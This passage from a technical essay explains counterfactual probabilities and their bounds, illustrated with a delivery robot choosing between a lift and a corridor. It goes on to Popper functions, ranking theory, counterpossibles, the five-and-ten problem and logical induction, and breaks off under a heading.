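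One morning the robot takes lift 1 and is on time. If Y = U, the coin came up 1, so the robot would have been on time in lift 0 too. If Y = X xor U, the coin came up 0, so the caretaker was in lift 0 and the robot would have been late. The probability that it would have been on time in lift 0 is therefore 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. Beckers discusses a more general version of this case and concludes that someone who has no idea which model is true can say only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

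Sending a second robot up lift 0 at the same moment would settle the question, because its arrival would show how the coin landed. A doctor who wonders whether a patient would have recovered without a drug cannot run an equivalent test, because there is no second copy of the patient.

### Necessity, sufficiency and both

Pearl defined three probabilities for such questions. Let x mean that a cause occurred and y that its effect occurred, and let x′ and y′ mean that they did not.

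- The **probability of necessity** (PN) is the probability that the effect would have been absent under do(x′), given that x and y both occurred.
- The **probability of sufficiency** (PS) is the probability that the effect would have occurred under do(x), given x′ and y′.
- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency** (PNS) is the probability that the effect would occur under do(x) and would be absent under do(x′).

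In the delivery robot example, the cause is taking the lift and the effect is arriving on time. PN is the probability that "I would have been late by the corridor" is true on a morning when the robot took the lift and was on time. PS is the probability that the robot would have been on time by the lift on a morning when it took the corridor and was late. PNS is the share of all mornings on which the robot would be on time by the lift and late by the corridor.

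PN matters in court, where a claim often depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway. *Counterfactual Probabilities* analyzes a hypothetical lawsuit by a man who received a free sample of a drug, took it and developed an ulcer. The case against the marketer depends on whether the man would have developed the ulcer without receiving the sample, while the case against the producer depends on whether he would have developed it without taking the drug. PS is more useful to a policy maker who wants to know what an exposure would do to currently healthy people.

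The robot's causal model gives all three values. The corridor is busy on 30% of mornings and the lift is on time on 90%, independently, so PNS is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. PN is 0.66, as before. PS is 0.9, because a crowd in the corridor has no bearing on the lift. A general identity connects them:

PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x′, y′) × PS.

For the robot this is 0.369 × 0.66 + 0.03 × 0.9, which is again 0.27.

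### What the manager can work out without a model

Suppose the manager has no causal model and no record of the alarm. She has a log of routes and arrivals, and she has run a trial in which she chose the route at random.

| | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Log: robot chose the lift | 0.369 | 0.041 |
| Log: robot chose the corridor | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Trial: sent by the lift | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trial: sent by the corridor | 0.7 | 0.3 |

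The corridor would make the robot late on 0.30 of all mornings. On 0.03 of them the robot chose the corridor and was late, so the other 0.27 must be mornings when it chose the lift. It chooses the lift on 0.41 of mornings, so the corridor would have made it late on 0.27/0.41, or 0.66, of those. This is a single value, but it does not yet account for the robot being on time. To include that, she must know how often the corridor would also have made the robot late on mornings when the lift did, and neither the log nor the trial contains this.

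The table divides the lift mornings into four types. All three columns agree with everything she knows.

| What would happen on a lift morning | Lowest PN | Causal model | Highest PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time by either route | 0.140 | 0.126 | 0.099 |
| On time only by the lift | 0.229 | 0.243 | 0.270 |
| On time only by the corridor | 0 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| Late by either route | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0 |

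PN is the second row divided by 0.369, the share of mornings when the robot took the lift and was on time, which puts it between 0.62 and 0.73. The alarm record would not narrow this range. The robot takes the lift exactly when the alarm sounds, so we already know from the route whether it sounded.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, which first appeared in 2000, derived general formulas for such ranges. For necessity,

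max(0, [P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, [P(y′ | do(x′)) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y)).

The robot is on time on 92.9% of mornings in the log, so the lower limit on PN is (0.929 − 0.7)/0.369 = 0.62. The upper limit is (0.3 − 0.03)/0.369 = 0.73. These limits are sharp, which means that for each limit, some causal model matches the data and reaches it. Only better data or a further assumption can narrow the range. Neither the log nor the trial alone would put any limits on PN.

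The trial alone does limit PNS:

max(0, P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x′))) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(y | do(x)), P(y′ | do(x′))).

This gives a range from 0.2 (0.9 − 0.7) to 0.3. With the log added, the lower limit is the largest of its earlier value, P(y) − P(y | do(x′)), and P(y | do(x)) − P(y). The upper limit is the smallest of its earlier value, P(x, y) + P(x′, y′), and P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x′)) + P(x, y′) + P(x′, y). For the robot, the log raises the lower limit to 0.929 − 0.7, or about 0.23, and leaves the upper limit at 0.3.

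Sufficiency turns out very differently:

max(0, [P(y | do(x)) − P(y)] / P(x′, y′)) ≤ PS ≤ min(1, [P(y | do(x)) − P(x, y)] / P(x′, y′)).

The lower fraction is negative and the upper one is about 18, so the range runs from 0 to 1. The robot takes the corridor and is late on only 3% of mornings. If it took the lift, it would be late on 10% of mornings, which could include all of the 3% or none of them. The value of 0.9 comes entirely from the causal model's assumption that lift delays and crowds are independent.

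### What monotonicity adds

Monotonicity is the assumption that the cause never prevents the effect. For the robot, it means that there is no morning when the lift would be late and the corridor would be on time. The third row of the table of lift mornings must then be 0, which leaves only the column with the lowest PN. Tian and Pearl show that with a log and a trial, monotonicity turns all three ranges into single numbers:

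- PN = [P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y)
- PS = [P(y | do(x)) − P(y)] / P(x′, y′)
- PNS = P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x′))

For the robot, these come to 0.62, −0.97 and 0.2. A probability cannot be negative, so the assumption must be false. It fails on the 7% of mornings when the corridor is clear and the lift is delayed. Calculating only PN, which came to 0.62, would not have revealed this.

A simple test can detect this mistake. Under monotonicity, P(y) cannot be greater than P(y | do(x)), but here P(y) is 0.929 and P(y | do(x)) is 0.9, so monotonicity is false. Passing the test shows only that some monotonic model fits the data. The building with two lifts passes, and because the lifts are equally reliable, monotonicity implies that they are always on time together or late together. This is true if they share a power supply, but it is false in the caretaker's building, which produces the same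 data.

Epidemiologists and courts often use a shortcut that needs only a log. If exposure is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. Courts have therefore treated an RR above 2 as showing that the exposure was more likely than not to have been necessary for the harm. The shortcut can fail when exposure is related to other causes, as it is for the robot. In its log, the robot is on time on 90% of lift trips and 95% of corridor trips, so RR is below 1 and the shortcut provides no evidence that the lift was necessary for arriving on time, even though the true PN is 0.66.

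### Larger models and better data

Each fact the manager knows about the robot fixes a sum of unknown shares in the table, and the quantity she wants to know is also a sum of these shares. She can therefore find its range with a linear programme, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Standard software solves it quickly. A larger model can have far more unknowns. For example, a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes can respond to them in 256 different ways, and each way needs its own share. The problem may also involve products of unknowns, which would make it nonlinear.

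In *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021) show that for discrete data it is enough to consider hidden factors with finitely many values. Finding the range then becomes a polynomial programme, in which unknowns can be multiplied together. Solving this exactly usually takes too much computation, so they approximate the range by random sampling.

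Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, works out when a single linear programme is enough to compute the bounds. The result covers diagrams in which each group of variables connected by hidden common causes has at most two such causes. Questions that compare two courses of events are more likely to fail the conditions. Suppose X affects W, W affects Y, and a hidden factor affects both X and W. Bounding the probability that Y would be 1 if X were 1 is a linear problem, but bounding the probability that Y would be 1 if X were 1 and 0 if X were 0 is not, because it involves multiplying the unknown probabilities of how W responds to X by those of how Y responds to W.

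Bellot's software, partialid, checks the conditions and computes the range. It also accepts assumptions such as monotonicity. In one example with a second hidden factor, this time affecting W and Y, the probability that Y would be 1 with X and 0 without it lies between 0 and 0.60. Adding the monotonicity assumption that X never lowers W reduces the upper limit to 0.45.

In *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, Rossetto and Antonucci (2026) calculate ranges for cases where nobody can draw the causal diagram. They use only the order of events that the question implies, since a cause must come before its effects. They group the unknowns that play the same part in the calculation, which in one example leaves 60 instead of 294,912. The ranges are valid but usually wider than those from a diagram.

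Facts recorded before the choice can also narrow a range. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) reviews methods that calculate limits within groups of similar cases and then average those limits. In a study of 192 breast-cancer patients, grouping lowered the upper limit on PNS from 0.237 to 0.168. Grouping may leave the range unchanged, but it never widens it.

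The counter at the corridor door is an example of both. Suppose the manager repeats her trial and notes the count each morning. Averaged over all mornings, PN still lies between 0.62 and 0.73. But it lies between 0.10 and 0.22 on mornings with a low count, and is at least 0.89 on mornings with a high count. An explainer usually knows whether the count was low or high, so it should report the range for that kind of morning rather than the average range.

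However, grouping cases by their features soon leaves too few cases in many groups. Deja cites a simulation with 15 yes-or-no features, five million cases from a trial and five million from a log. Only 529 of the 32,768 possible feature combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both. Deja's own method merges combinations into a few groups that keep most of the relevant information. In one set of simulations with 1,500 cases, it narrowed the bounds 80% to 85% as much as the full set of features would allow.

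Limits estimated from a small sample also tend to be too close together, because the lower limit is the largest of several noisily estimated terms and the upper limit is the smallest of another set. In Deja's simulations, the usual allowance for sampling error covered the true limit in as few as 78.5% of runs. Choosing the terms on one part of the data and estimating them on another raised that minimum to 93% but widened the intervals.

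### What licenses a single number

Pearl would say that one of the two models of the lifts is true, and that the range from 0 to 1 exists only because we don't know which. On his view, hidden factors such as a patient's physiology and history fully determine each result, so every counterfactual has a definite answer even if no data could reveal it.

Dawid's objection, as Beckers presents it, is that "hidden factor" can mean two things. It may be only a label for the individual case, like a patient's name, which contains no information about the world. Or it may stand for real features of the patient. Anyone who measured those features could then predict without error how the patient would respond to each treatment, and Dawid sees no scientific reason to believe that such prediction is always possible.

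Beckers argues that realistic hidden factors can be missing even in a world that is deterministic at the finest level. Suppose a process has six possible states at that level, and the state determines the result, Y. A modeller uses a coarser variable, Z, which records only whether the process was in state six. When Z is "no", Y is still uncertain. The modeller could try to remove this uncertainty by adding a variable, W, that distinguishes the other five states. But Beckers requires that every combination of values make sense, so W must also be able to vary when Z is "yes". That would split state six, which is supposed to be indivisible.

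The obvious reply is to replace Z with a better variable. Beckers answers that nobody has a criterion for "better" that does not assume the conclusion, and that useful concepts such as inflation have no fixed translation into finer ones. But the argument depends heavily on the requirement about combinations, and someone who allowed W to be "not applicable" when Z is "yes" could escape it.

Beckers's independence rule for complete models, which gave 0.59 for the robot with the chancy corridor, also gives a single value here. Suppose the robot has an irreducible chance of one half of being on time in each lift, with no coin, power supply or caretaker determining the outcome. Being on time in lift 1 is then no evidence about lift 0, so the probability that the robot would have been on time in lift 0 is one half.

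Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, arrive at the same values. In such a network, each variable has a table of its probabilities for every setting of its direct causes. They assume that the outcomes for different rows of a table are independent, and prove that every deterministic model that satisfies this assumption and matches the tables gives a counterfactual the same probability. This probability is a sum of products of table entries, so one can often estimate it from a log without running a trial. They note that using a Bayesian network already assumes independence between the tables of different variables. Independence between rows of the same table is an extra assumption, which they consider reasonable when one can observe all of a variable's direct causes.

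Beckers proves that the two proposals are equivalent and points out that Dawid himself once suggested the same kind of independence for models that contain every relevant factor. Beckers also cites a Russian roulette example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which one gun has six chambers, another has seven, and each holds a single bullet. Someone who survives with the six-chamber gun would have had a 6/7 probability of surviving with the seven-chamber gun, and their actual survival does not change that probability.

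Even with this independence, we keep what actually happened if the antecedent would have made no difference to it. Ann's decision to turn down the bet was not a cause of how the coin landed, so in Beckers's account the coin still lands heads when we suppose that she bet, and she wins.

The proposal depends on the model being complete. If the lifts do share a power supply, the right answer is 1 rather than one half. An analyst could make the same mistake with the delivery robot by treating route and arrival as a complete model and taking the probabilities from the manager's trial. Under that model, the robot's punctual arrival by lift gives no information about the corridor, and PN comes out as 0.30. This value is impossible because it falls outside the range from 0.62 to 0.73, so the range is worth computing even when the analyst intends to report a single number.

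Someone who thinks the power supply and the caretaker are equally likely will also answer one half, but for a different reason. Inspecting the building can change that person's answer to 0 or 1, whereas no inspection can change an answer of one half that reflects irreducible chance.

### Choosing how much the two courses of events share

Pearl's method keeps all the background factors the same in the actual and the altered course of events, and Beckers's keeps only the real ones. *Counterfactual Spaces* leaves the amount of sharing to the modeller. It puts the actual and the altered course of events into one joint probability distribution, which specifies how strongly they depend on each other. For the robot that took lift 1 and was on time, the choices include these:

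| How the lifts are related | Both on time | Only lift 1 | Only lift 0 | Neither | Probability that lift 0 would have been on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always alike | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Usually alike | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always opposite | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, each lift is on time half the time. The "always alike" row is the case with the shared power supply, the "always opposite" row is the case with the caretaker, and the "independent" row gives the answer for a complete model.

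Partial dependence between the actual and alternative outcomes is often the most natural choice. The paper describes a disease that 90% of patients survive. If a patient survived, the probability of surviving in the alternative course of events is about 0.99, and if the patient died, the probability of dying there too is 0.9. The patient's underlying health is the same in both, but other chance factors differ. General conditions may also differ. If the health system has collapsed in the alternative, a patient who actually survived has a 2/3 probability of surviving there, still above the average of about 0.60 for all patients.

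The causal version of the framework adds a rule that intervening in one course of events has no effect on the other. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one row of the table over another, so the framework makes the disagreement between Pearl and Beckers easy to state but does not settle it. It is useful in practice because a designer has to write the dependence down, where others can question it. For the delivery robot with its log and trial, this is the dependence between lift delays and crowds, and every choice that fits the data gives a PN between 0.62 and 0.73.

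### When to report a range and when a point

A range is enough if every value in it supports the same decision. The manager knows that the lift makes the robot late one time in ten. The corridor would have been far riskier that morning whether its chance of making the robot late was 0.62 or 0.73, so she can conclude that the lift was the right choice.

If the decision depends on where in the range the value lies, more data would be worth having. Deja gives the example of a health authority that wants to give a scarce vaccine first to the group with the larger share of people who would survive with it and die without it. A trial puts this share between 20% and 57% for older patients and between 10% and 55% for younger ones, so either group could deserve priority. Records of what people chose for themselves can narrow the ranges to 20–40% for older patients and 40–55% for younger ones, which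 puts the younger patients first.

A single number is appropriate when the speaker can state the assumption behind it and has some reason to believe that assumption. The best cases are systems whose designers built in the randomness, such as a simulator that draws a separate random number for each route. For the delivery robot, 0.66 depends on lift delays being unrelated to crowds. The explainer could check this with a camera in the corridor on mornings when the lift was late. If the corridor was busy on about two thirds of those mornings, 0.66 is right, and if it was busy on all of them, the value is 0.62. A camera could not record chance hold-ups that would have happened only if the robot had been in the corridor. For those, the explainer has to defend independence on other grounds or keep the range.

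An estimate that depends on strong assumptions can look much more certain than the evidence warrants. Rossetto and Antonucci re-examine well-known admissions records from the University of California, Berkeley, to estimate the direct effect of an applicant's gender on admission, apart from its effect on the choice of department. One standard set of causal assumptions gives 0.043, which suggests almost no direct effect. Without those assumptions, the same records are consistent with any value from about −0.69 to 0.69. Publishing only the 0.043 would therefore give the false impression that the records rule out discrimination.

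If the range runs from 0 to 1, the explainer should state that the evidence does not settle the question rather than report the midpoint. For the robot's probability of sufficiency, the midpoint would be 0.5. A user would take that to mean the lift had only an even chance of success, when the true value is 0.9.

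## When the antecedent has probability zero or is impossible

A causal model never conditions on the corridor trip, but two other formal systems do. They let the robot stay certain that it took the lift and still hold a conditional belief about the corridor. Both work when the antecedent is false but possible. They help much less when it could not have been true, as can happen when a program supposes that its own code produced a different output.

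### Conditional probability without division

An event can have probability 0 and still be possible. In *Conditional Probabilities*, Kenny Easwaran gives the example of a random point on a globe. The probability that it lies exactly on a particular line of longitude is 0. Given that it does, the probability that it is in the northern hemisphere seems to be one half, although the ratio formula gives 0/0.

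In 1955 Karl Popper proposed taking conditional probability as basic and defining ordinary probability in terms of it. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, adapted the proposal to suppositions that a person knows to be false. His version has six axioms, which hold for all statements A, B and C:

1. P(A | B) is never negative.
2. P(A | A) = 1.
3. P(not A | C) = 1 − P(A | C), unless P(not C | C) = 1.
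4. If P(A | B) and P(B | A) are both 1, then P(C | A) = P(C | B).
5. P(A and B | C) = P(B and A | C).
6. P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | A and C).

The ordinary probability of A is its probability given a tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not". If C is a tautology, the sixth axiom becomes P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). When P(A) is above 0, dividing both sides by it gives the usual formula for P(B | A). When P(A) is 0, the axiom becomes 0 = 0 × P(B | A), which holds for any value of P(B | A).

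If there are finitely many possibilities, a Popper function amounts to a stack of ordinary probability distributions, in which each possibility has a positive probability in at most one layer. To condition on A, one finds the first layer that gives A a positive probability and applies the usual formula there. For the delivery robot, which is late in the corridor exactly when the corridor is busy, the stack might use either of two second layers:

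| Route and corridor | Layer 1 | Layer 2, first version | Layer 2, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, busy | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift, clear | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, busy | 0 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Corridor, clear | 0 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

The probability of being late given the corridor is 0.05 with one second layer and 0.66 with the other. Both stacks satisfy all six axioms, and so would a stack that gave any other value. More generally, Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, shows that taking the values for zero-probability conditions from one Popper function and all the other values from another still gives a Popper function. Two robots could therefore agree completely about what happened but differ by any amount on the probability of being late given the corridor. Popper's axioms allow this probability to be defined, but its value has to come from another source,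 such as a causal model.

Contradictory conditions can also cause errors in programs that use Popper functions, because every statement has probability 1 given a contradiction. Stalnaker adopts this convention partly for formal convenience. Suppose the robot conditions its Popper function on "I took the lift" and later supposes that it took the corridor. It is then conditioning on "I took the lift and I took the corridor", so "late" and "on time" both get probability 1. For this reason, Easwaran thinks Popper functions don't help an agent that needs to withdraw something it has learned.

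In *Rational Belief Change, Popper Functions and Counterfactuals*, Harper used Popper functions to model such withdrawals, but also noticed that conditioning one produces an ordinary probability function, with no lower layers to fall back on. Someone would therefore have to write a new second layer after every observation.

### Ranks in place of probabilities

Wolfgang Spohn introduced ranking functions in 1988 to handle repeated changes of belief. A rank, written κ, is a whole number or infinity that measures how strongly an agent disbelieves a statement. Huber, in *Ranking Theory*, gives these rules:

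- A tautology has rank 0 and a contradiction has rank ∞.
- κ(A or B) is the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B).
- κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A), provided that κ(A) is finite.

An agent believes a statement when its negation has a rank above 0. If a statement and its negation both have rank 0, the agent suspends judgment. A statement's rank can be understood as the number of independent, barely reliable witnesses it would take to make the agent stop disbelieving it, so a statement with rank 3 would take three.

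Suppose the robot finds it mildly surprising for the alarm to sound in a clear corridor. It could rank the four worlds in two ways:

| World | Ranking for "if I took the corridor" | Ranking for "if I had taken the corridor" |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, busy | 0 | 0 |
| Lift, clear | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor, busy, so late | 4 | 3 |
| Corridor, clear, so on time | 3 | 4 |

In the right-hand column, the corridor has rank 3, the smaller of 3 and 4. Given the corridor, being late has rank 3 − 3 = 0 and being on time has rank 4 − 3 = 1. The robot therefore believes it would have been late had it taken the corridor, even though it firmly believes it took the lift.

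Subtraction fails only if the corridor has infinite rank, since ∞ − ∞ is undefined, like 0/0. The conditional ranks then have to be stipulated. Goldszmidt and Pearl suggest ∞ for every statement, while Huber suggests 0 for every consistent one. A designer can avoid the problem by giving every consistent statement a finite rank, which is always possible.

Ranks can also be used to revise beliefs more than once. In one of Huber's examples, Sophia expects rain on Tuesday and sun on Wednesday, and believes that forecasts are always right. When she hears a forecast of rain for both days, she gives up her belief in a sunny Wednesday. Tuesday then turns out sunny, so she stops trusting forecasts completely and goes back to expecting sun on Wednesday. A ranking function can guide this second revision because the first one gives her a complete new set of ranks.

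Ranks cannot provide anything corresponding to 0.66. Doubling every rank does not change any of the agent's beliefs, so a conditional rank of 1 does not stand for any particular probability. A robot with a credence of 0.66 that the corridor was busy might well find neither state surprising. It would then give both corridor worlds the same rank and suspend judgment about being late, which would not help the manager compare the corridor with the lift.

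Small risks also don't add up under ranks. Suppose a route has ten independent hazards and the robot gives each a rank of 1. Meeting at least one of them also has rank 1, so the robot still disbelieves that it will happen. If each hazard had a probability of 0.1, the probability of meeting at least one would be about 65%. The advantage of ranks is that an agent can safely join its beliefs with "and", which it couldn't do if it believed whatever was 95% probable.

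### Why conditioning still answers the wrong question

The left-hand column of the ranking table follows the same rules but leads to the opposite answer. It covers the possibility that the robot really did take the corridor and its log is wrong. Because of how the robot chooses routes, this would suggest that the corridor was clear. Given that the robot took the corridor, being late has rank 4 − 3 = 1, so the robot would believe that it was on time.

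That is a sensible answer to an indicative question. Easwaran regards conditional probability as closer to an indicative conditional than to a subjunctive one. Ordinary conditional ranks are similar, since they represent how the agent's current beliefs would change if it learned that the antecedent was true. To get a counterfactual answer, the designer has to choose the numbers for the corridor worlds by asking what would have stayed the same, using a causal model or a measure of closeness.

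The two uses are easy to confuse because they can share the same mathematics, and a program could use the same code for both. Adam Grove showed in 1988 that nested spheres of worlds, much like those Lewis used for counterfactuals, can represent changes of belief. Lewis put the actual world at the centre and measured distance by similarity, while Grove put all the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs at the centre and measured distance by implausibility. Spohn argues that ranks are a better foundation for conditionals than either spheres or orderings of belief, but a designer who adopts them must still decide what the ranks measure.

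### Supposing the impossible

The robot could have ended up in the corridor on its trip, since someone could have pushed it in. But suppose the robot says, "Had my program responded to the alarm with 'corridor', I would have been late." The program is deterministic, and its code makes it respond to every alarm with "lift". Its output for that input is therefore a mathematical fact, like 7 being prime. Different code could have produced "corridor", but the sentence is about this code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) asks which laws of logic would fail under such a supposition, and what else would change as a result.

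Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. On Lewis's account, every counterpossible is true. There are no possible worlds where the antecedent holds, so there are none where it holds and the consequent fails. This view is called vacuism, and its best-known current defender is Timothy Williamson. Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, gives a proof that runs roughly as follows:

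1. Suppose A is impossible. Then A would be false whatever else were true, so if A were true, A would be false.
2. If A were true, A would be true.
3. Any statement B follows logically from "A is true and A is false".
4. Whatever follows logically from things that would be true would also be true.
5. So if A were true, B would be true, whatever B is.

The first step relies on Williamson's view that a statement is necessary when it would be true whatever were the case. *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives a more general argument. Suppose the truth of a counterfactual depends only on the set of possible worlds where its antecedent is true and the set of those where its consequent is also true. If the antecedent is impossible, both sets are empty, so all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents (counterpossibles) must have the same truth value. "If A were true, A would be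 true" is surely true for every A, even an impossible one, so all counterpossibles must be true.

Opponents of vacuism reply with examples such as one from Daniel Nolan. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, but it seems plainly false that if Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would have cared. They would never have heard about it. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, among others, think such cases refute vacuism.

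Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, show how a counterpossible can be false by adding impossible worlds to the usual possible ones. At a possible world, "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are, but at an impossible world the model assigns a truth value to each sentence directly, so "A and B" can be true while B is false. A counterpossible is false if its consequent is false at one of the closest impossible worlds where its antecedent is true. They also require every possible world to be closer than any impossible one, so counterfactuals with possible antecedents keep their usual truth values.

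On this account, the fourth step of Torza's proof holds only for possible antecedents. Berto and colleagues readily accept this restriction, because they think it wrong to say that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. Names for the same thing also stop being interchangeable. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", for example, both name Venus. It is true that if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus, but on this account it does not follow that Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus.

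Williamson thinks the intuition about Hobbes comes from a rule of thumb much like the Ramsey test. People accept that the children would not have cared, so they reject the claim that the children would have. The rule works well for possible antecedents but gives wrong answers for impossible ones. In a shorter paper, *Counterpossibles*, he compares vacuous counterpossibles to general statements about things that do not exist. Logicians count "every golden mountain is a valley" as true because there are no golden mountains, even though it sounds odd.

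Torza raises a problem for this explanation. If people rejected one of two inconsistent claims under every supposition, then on Williamson's account of necessity they would judge that no truth is necessary. For example, if they supposed that Hesperus is not Phosphorus, they would reject "Hesperus is Phosphorus" and so conclude that it could have been false. Torza suggests that people avoid inconsistency only when the supposition is consistent. This suggestion is compatible with vacuism, but Williamson would then have to explain the intuition about Hobbes differently, perhaps by saying that few people notice anything inconsistent in squaring the circle.

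Vacuism gives both "I would have been late" and "I would have been on time" a value of 1 when the antecedent is impossible, so neither is worth reporting. A robot that accepts vacuism should instead report that its program could not have responded differently. Williamson makes a similar point about conversation. Someone who knows that Hobbes could not have squared the circle should say so, rather than say that if he had, he would have become Lord Chancellor.

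Impossible worlds allow the two sentences to have different truth values, but they don't provide a credence for either. Someone still has to decide which impossible worlds are closest and how to divide probability among them, and logic gives little guidance because these worlds need not obey it. *The Problem of Counterpossibles* (Ferreira, 2018) discusses a compromise that uses only logically possible worlds. This could help with sentences about whales being fish, but not with sentences about a program whose code logically determines its output.

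### The five-and-ten problem

Vacuous truth can also lead a program to make a bad choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and whose only goal is to get as much money as possible. Suppose the agent has access to its own code and spends a long but limited time searching for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

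Such a proof exists, though it should not. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", where "if" is the material conditional.

1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for the agent to find.
2. Then the agent takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its antecedent is false.
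4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning about the agent's code.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S.
6. So S is provable. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent's mistake is to treat S as a guide to what would happen. S is true as a material conditional, but if the agent had taken the $10, it would have got $10. Thinking for longer does not help, because the proof contains no error to find. If someone asked the agent to explain itself, it could reply, "Had I taken the $10, I would have got nothing," and support this with a computer-checked proof and a credence of 1.

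As a simple check for this, a system that has proved "if A, then B" should also try to prove "if A, then not B". If it succeeds, it has shown only that A is false. Here, the rules of the situation also allow a proof that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10. Taking the $10 would then lead to two different amounts, whereas in a causal model each variable has exactly one value after an intervention. *provability counterfactuals vs three* (2015) proposes using the axioms of Galles and Pearl to test proof-based counterfactuals in this way.

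Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that, roughly, one can identify the genuine consequence by the length of its proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this method gives the wrong answer. One option in that case pays 10 if ordinary arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. Nearly everyone believes that arithmetic is consistent, so intuitively the option would pay 10, but the method gives 0.

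### Credences about unproved statements

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* suggested that a better account of uncertainty about logic might help with these problems. Logical induction, which appeared the following year, is such an account, and assigns credences to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, if a particular far-off digit of π is too hard to compute, it learns to give a credence of about 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7. It treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and sets prices that no feasible trading strategy can exploit indefinitely.

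This gives sensible values to open questions, but not to conditionals whose antecedents are known to be false. Once there is a proof that the robot's program responds to the alarm with "lift", the credence that it responds with "corridor" approaches 0, and dividing by that credence eventually fails as before.

Dividing while the credence is still above 0 does not solve the problem either. Suppose the share for "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10" costs $0.001 and the share for "the agent takes the $10 and gets $0" costs $0.009. Given that the agent takes the $10, the probability of getting $10 is only 0.001/0.010, or 0.1. The agent expects about $1 from the $10 bill, so it takes the $5. Both shares then turn out worthless, whatever their relative prices, so the outcome does not correct the 0.1. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this difficulty as an inability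 to observe the results of actions an agent does not take. The robot's log has the same limitation on mornings with an alarm.

Even a well-informed credence may be an answer to the indicative question rather than the counterfactual one. Suppose the robot has not yet worked out what its program will do with a certain alarm. If it learns that the output is "corridor", it might infer that the programmers knew this alarm to be unreliable, and so become more confident that the corridor is clear. That would be a good inference, but the output would not have caused the corridor to be clear.

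*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* defends using conditional expectations anyway. It argues that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but concedes that the kind of agent it recommends behaves foolishly in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. Even if the argument holds for an agent that is still choosing, it does not give an explainer a number after the event, when the conditional expectation is undefined.

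### Treating the output as something that can be set

Soares and Fallenstein discuss two ways to formalize decisions that involve counterpossibles, one based on proof search and the other on graphical models. The graphical approach is more practical for an explainer. It treats the program's output as a variable in a causal model and sets its value by intervention. For the five-and-ten agent, the explainer sets the choice to "$10" and reads off the payment of $10. For the robot, the explainer sets the output to "corridor", keeps the alarm and the crowd as they were, and gets 0.66.

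The altered model contains no contradiction, because it no longer has the rule linking the alarm to the output. But the sentence is now about what would have happened if "corridor" had reached the robot's wheels instead of "lift", rather than what the original code would have done if mathematics had been different. Users usually want to know the effect of the different output, so the explainer should word the antecedent that way.

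The method also assumes that the rest of the system would respond normally to an output it never receives in practice. Suppose the robot has a safety brake that engages whenever the robot enters the corridor during an alarm. The brake has never engaged, because the route program never sends the robot there during an alarm. If the model leaves out the brake, the answer is 0.66, even though the brake would have stopped the robot and certainly made it late.

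Finally, the designer must decide what else changes along with the output. Suppose two robots run the same program and hear the same alarm, and if both enter the corridor, they block each other and are late. If the intervention changes only one robot's route, the other still takes the lift, and the probability of being late is 0.66. If it changes the program's response to the alarm, both robots enter the corridor and the probability is 1. A manager who might have redirected one robot by hand needs the 0.66 figure, while an engineer considering a software change for both needs the figure of 1.

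## Grading false statements by how much must change to prove them

Setting the robot's output to "corridor" requires a causal model of the robot and its surroundings. Some AI systems have no such model. They store what they accept as a list of logical formulas and act on what they can prove from it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord designed their 2017 system for such agents. It grades a false statement by how much the list would have to change before the agent could prove the statement without contradicting itself. They describe the system as work in progress.

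### Beliefs and how reasonable they are

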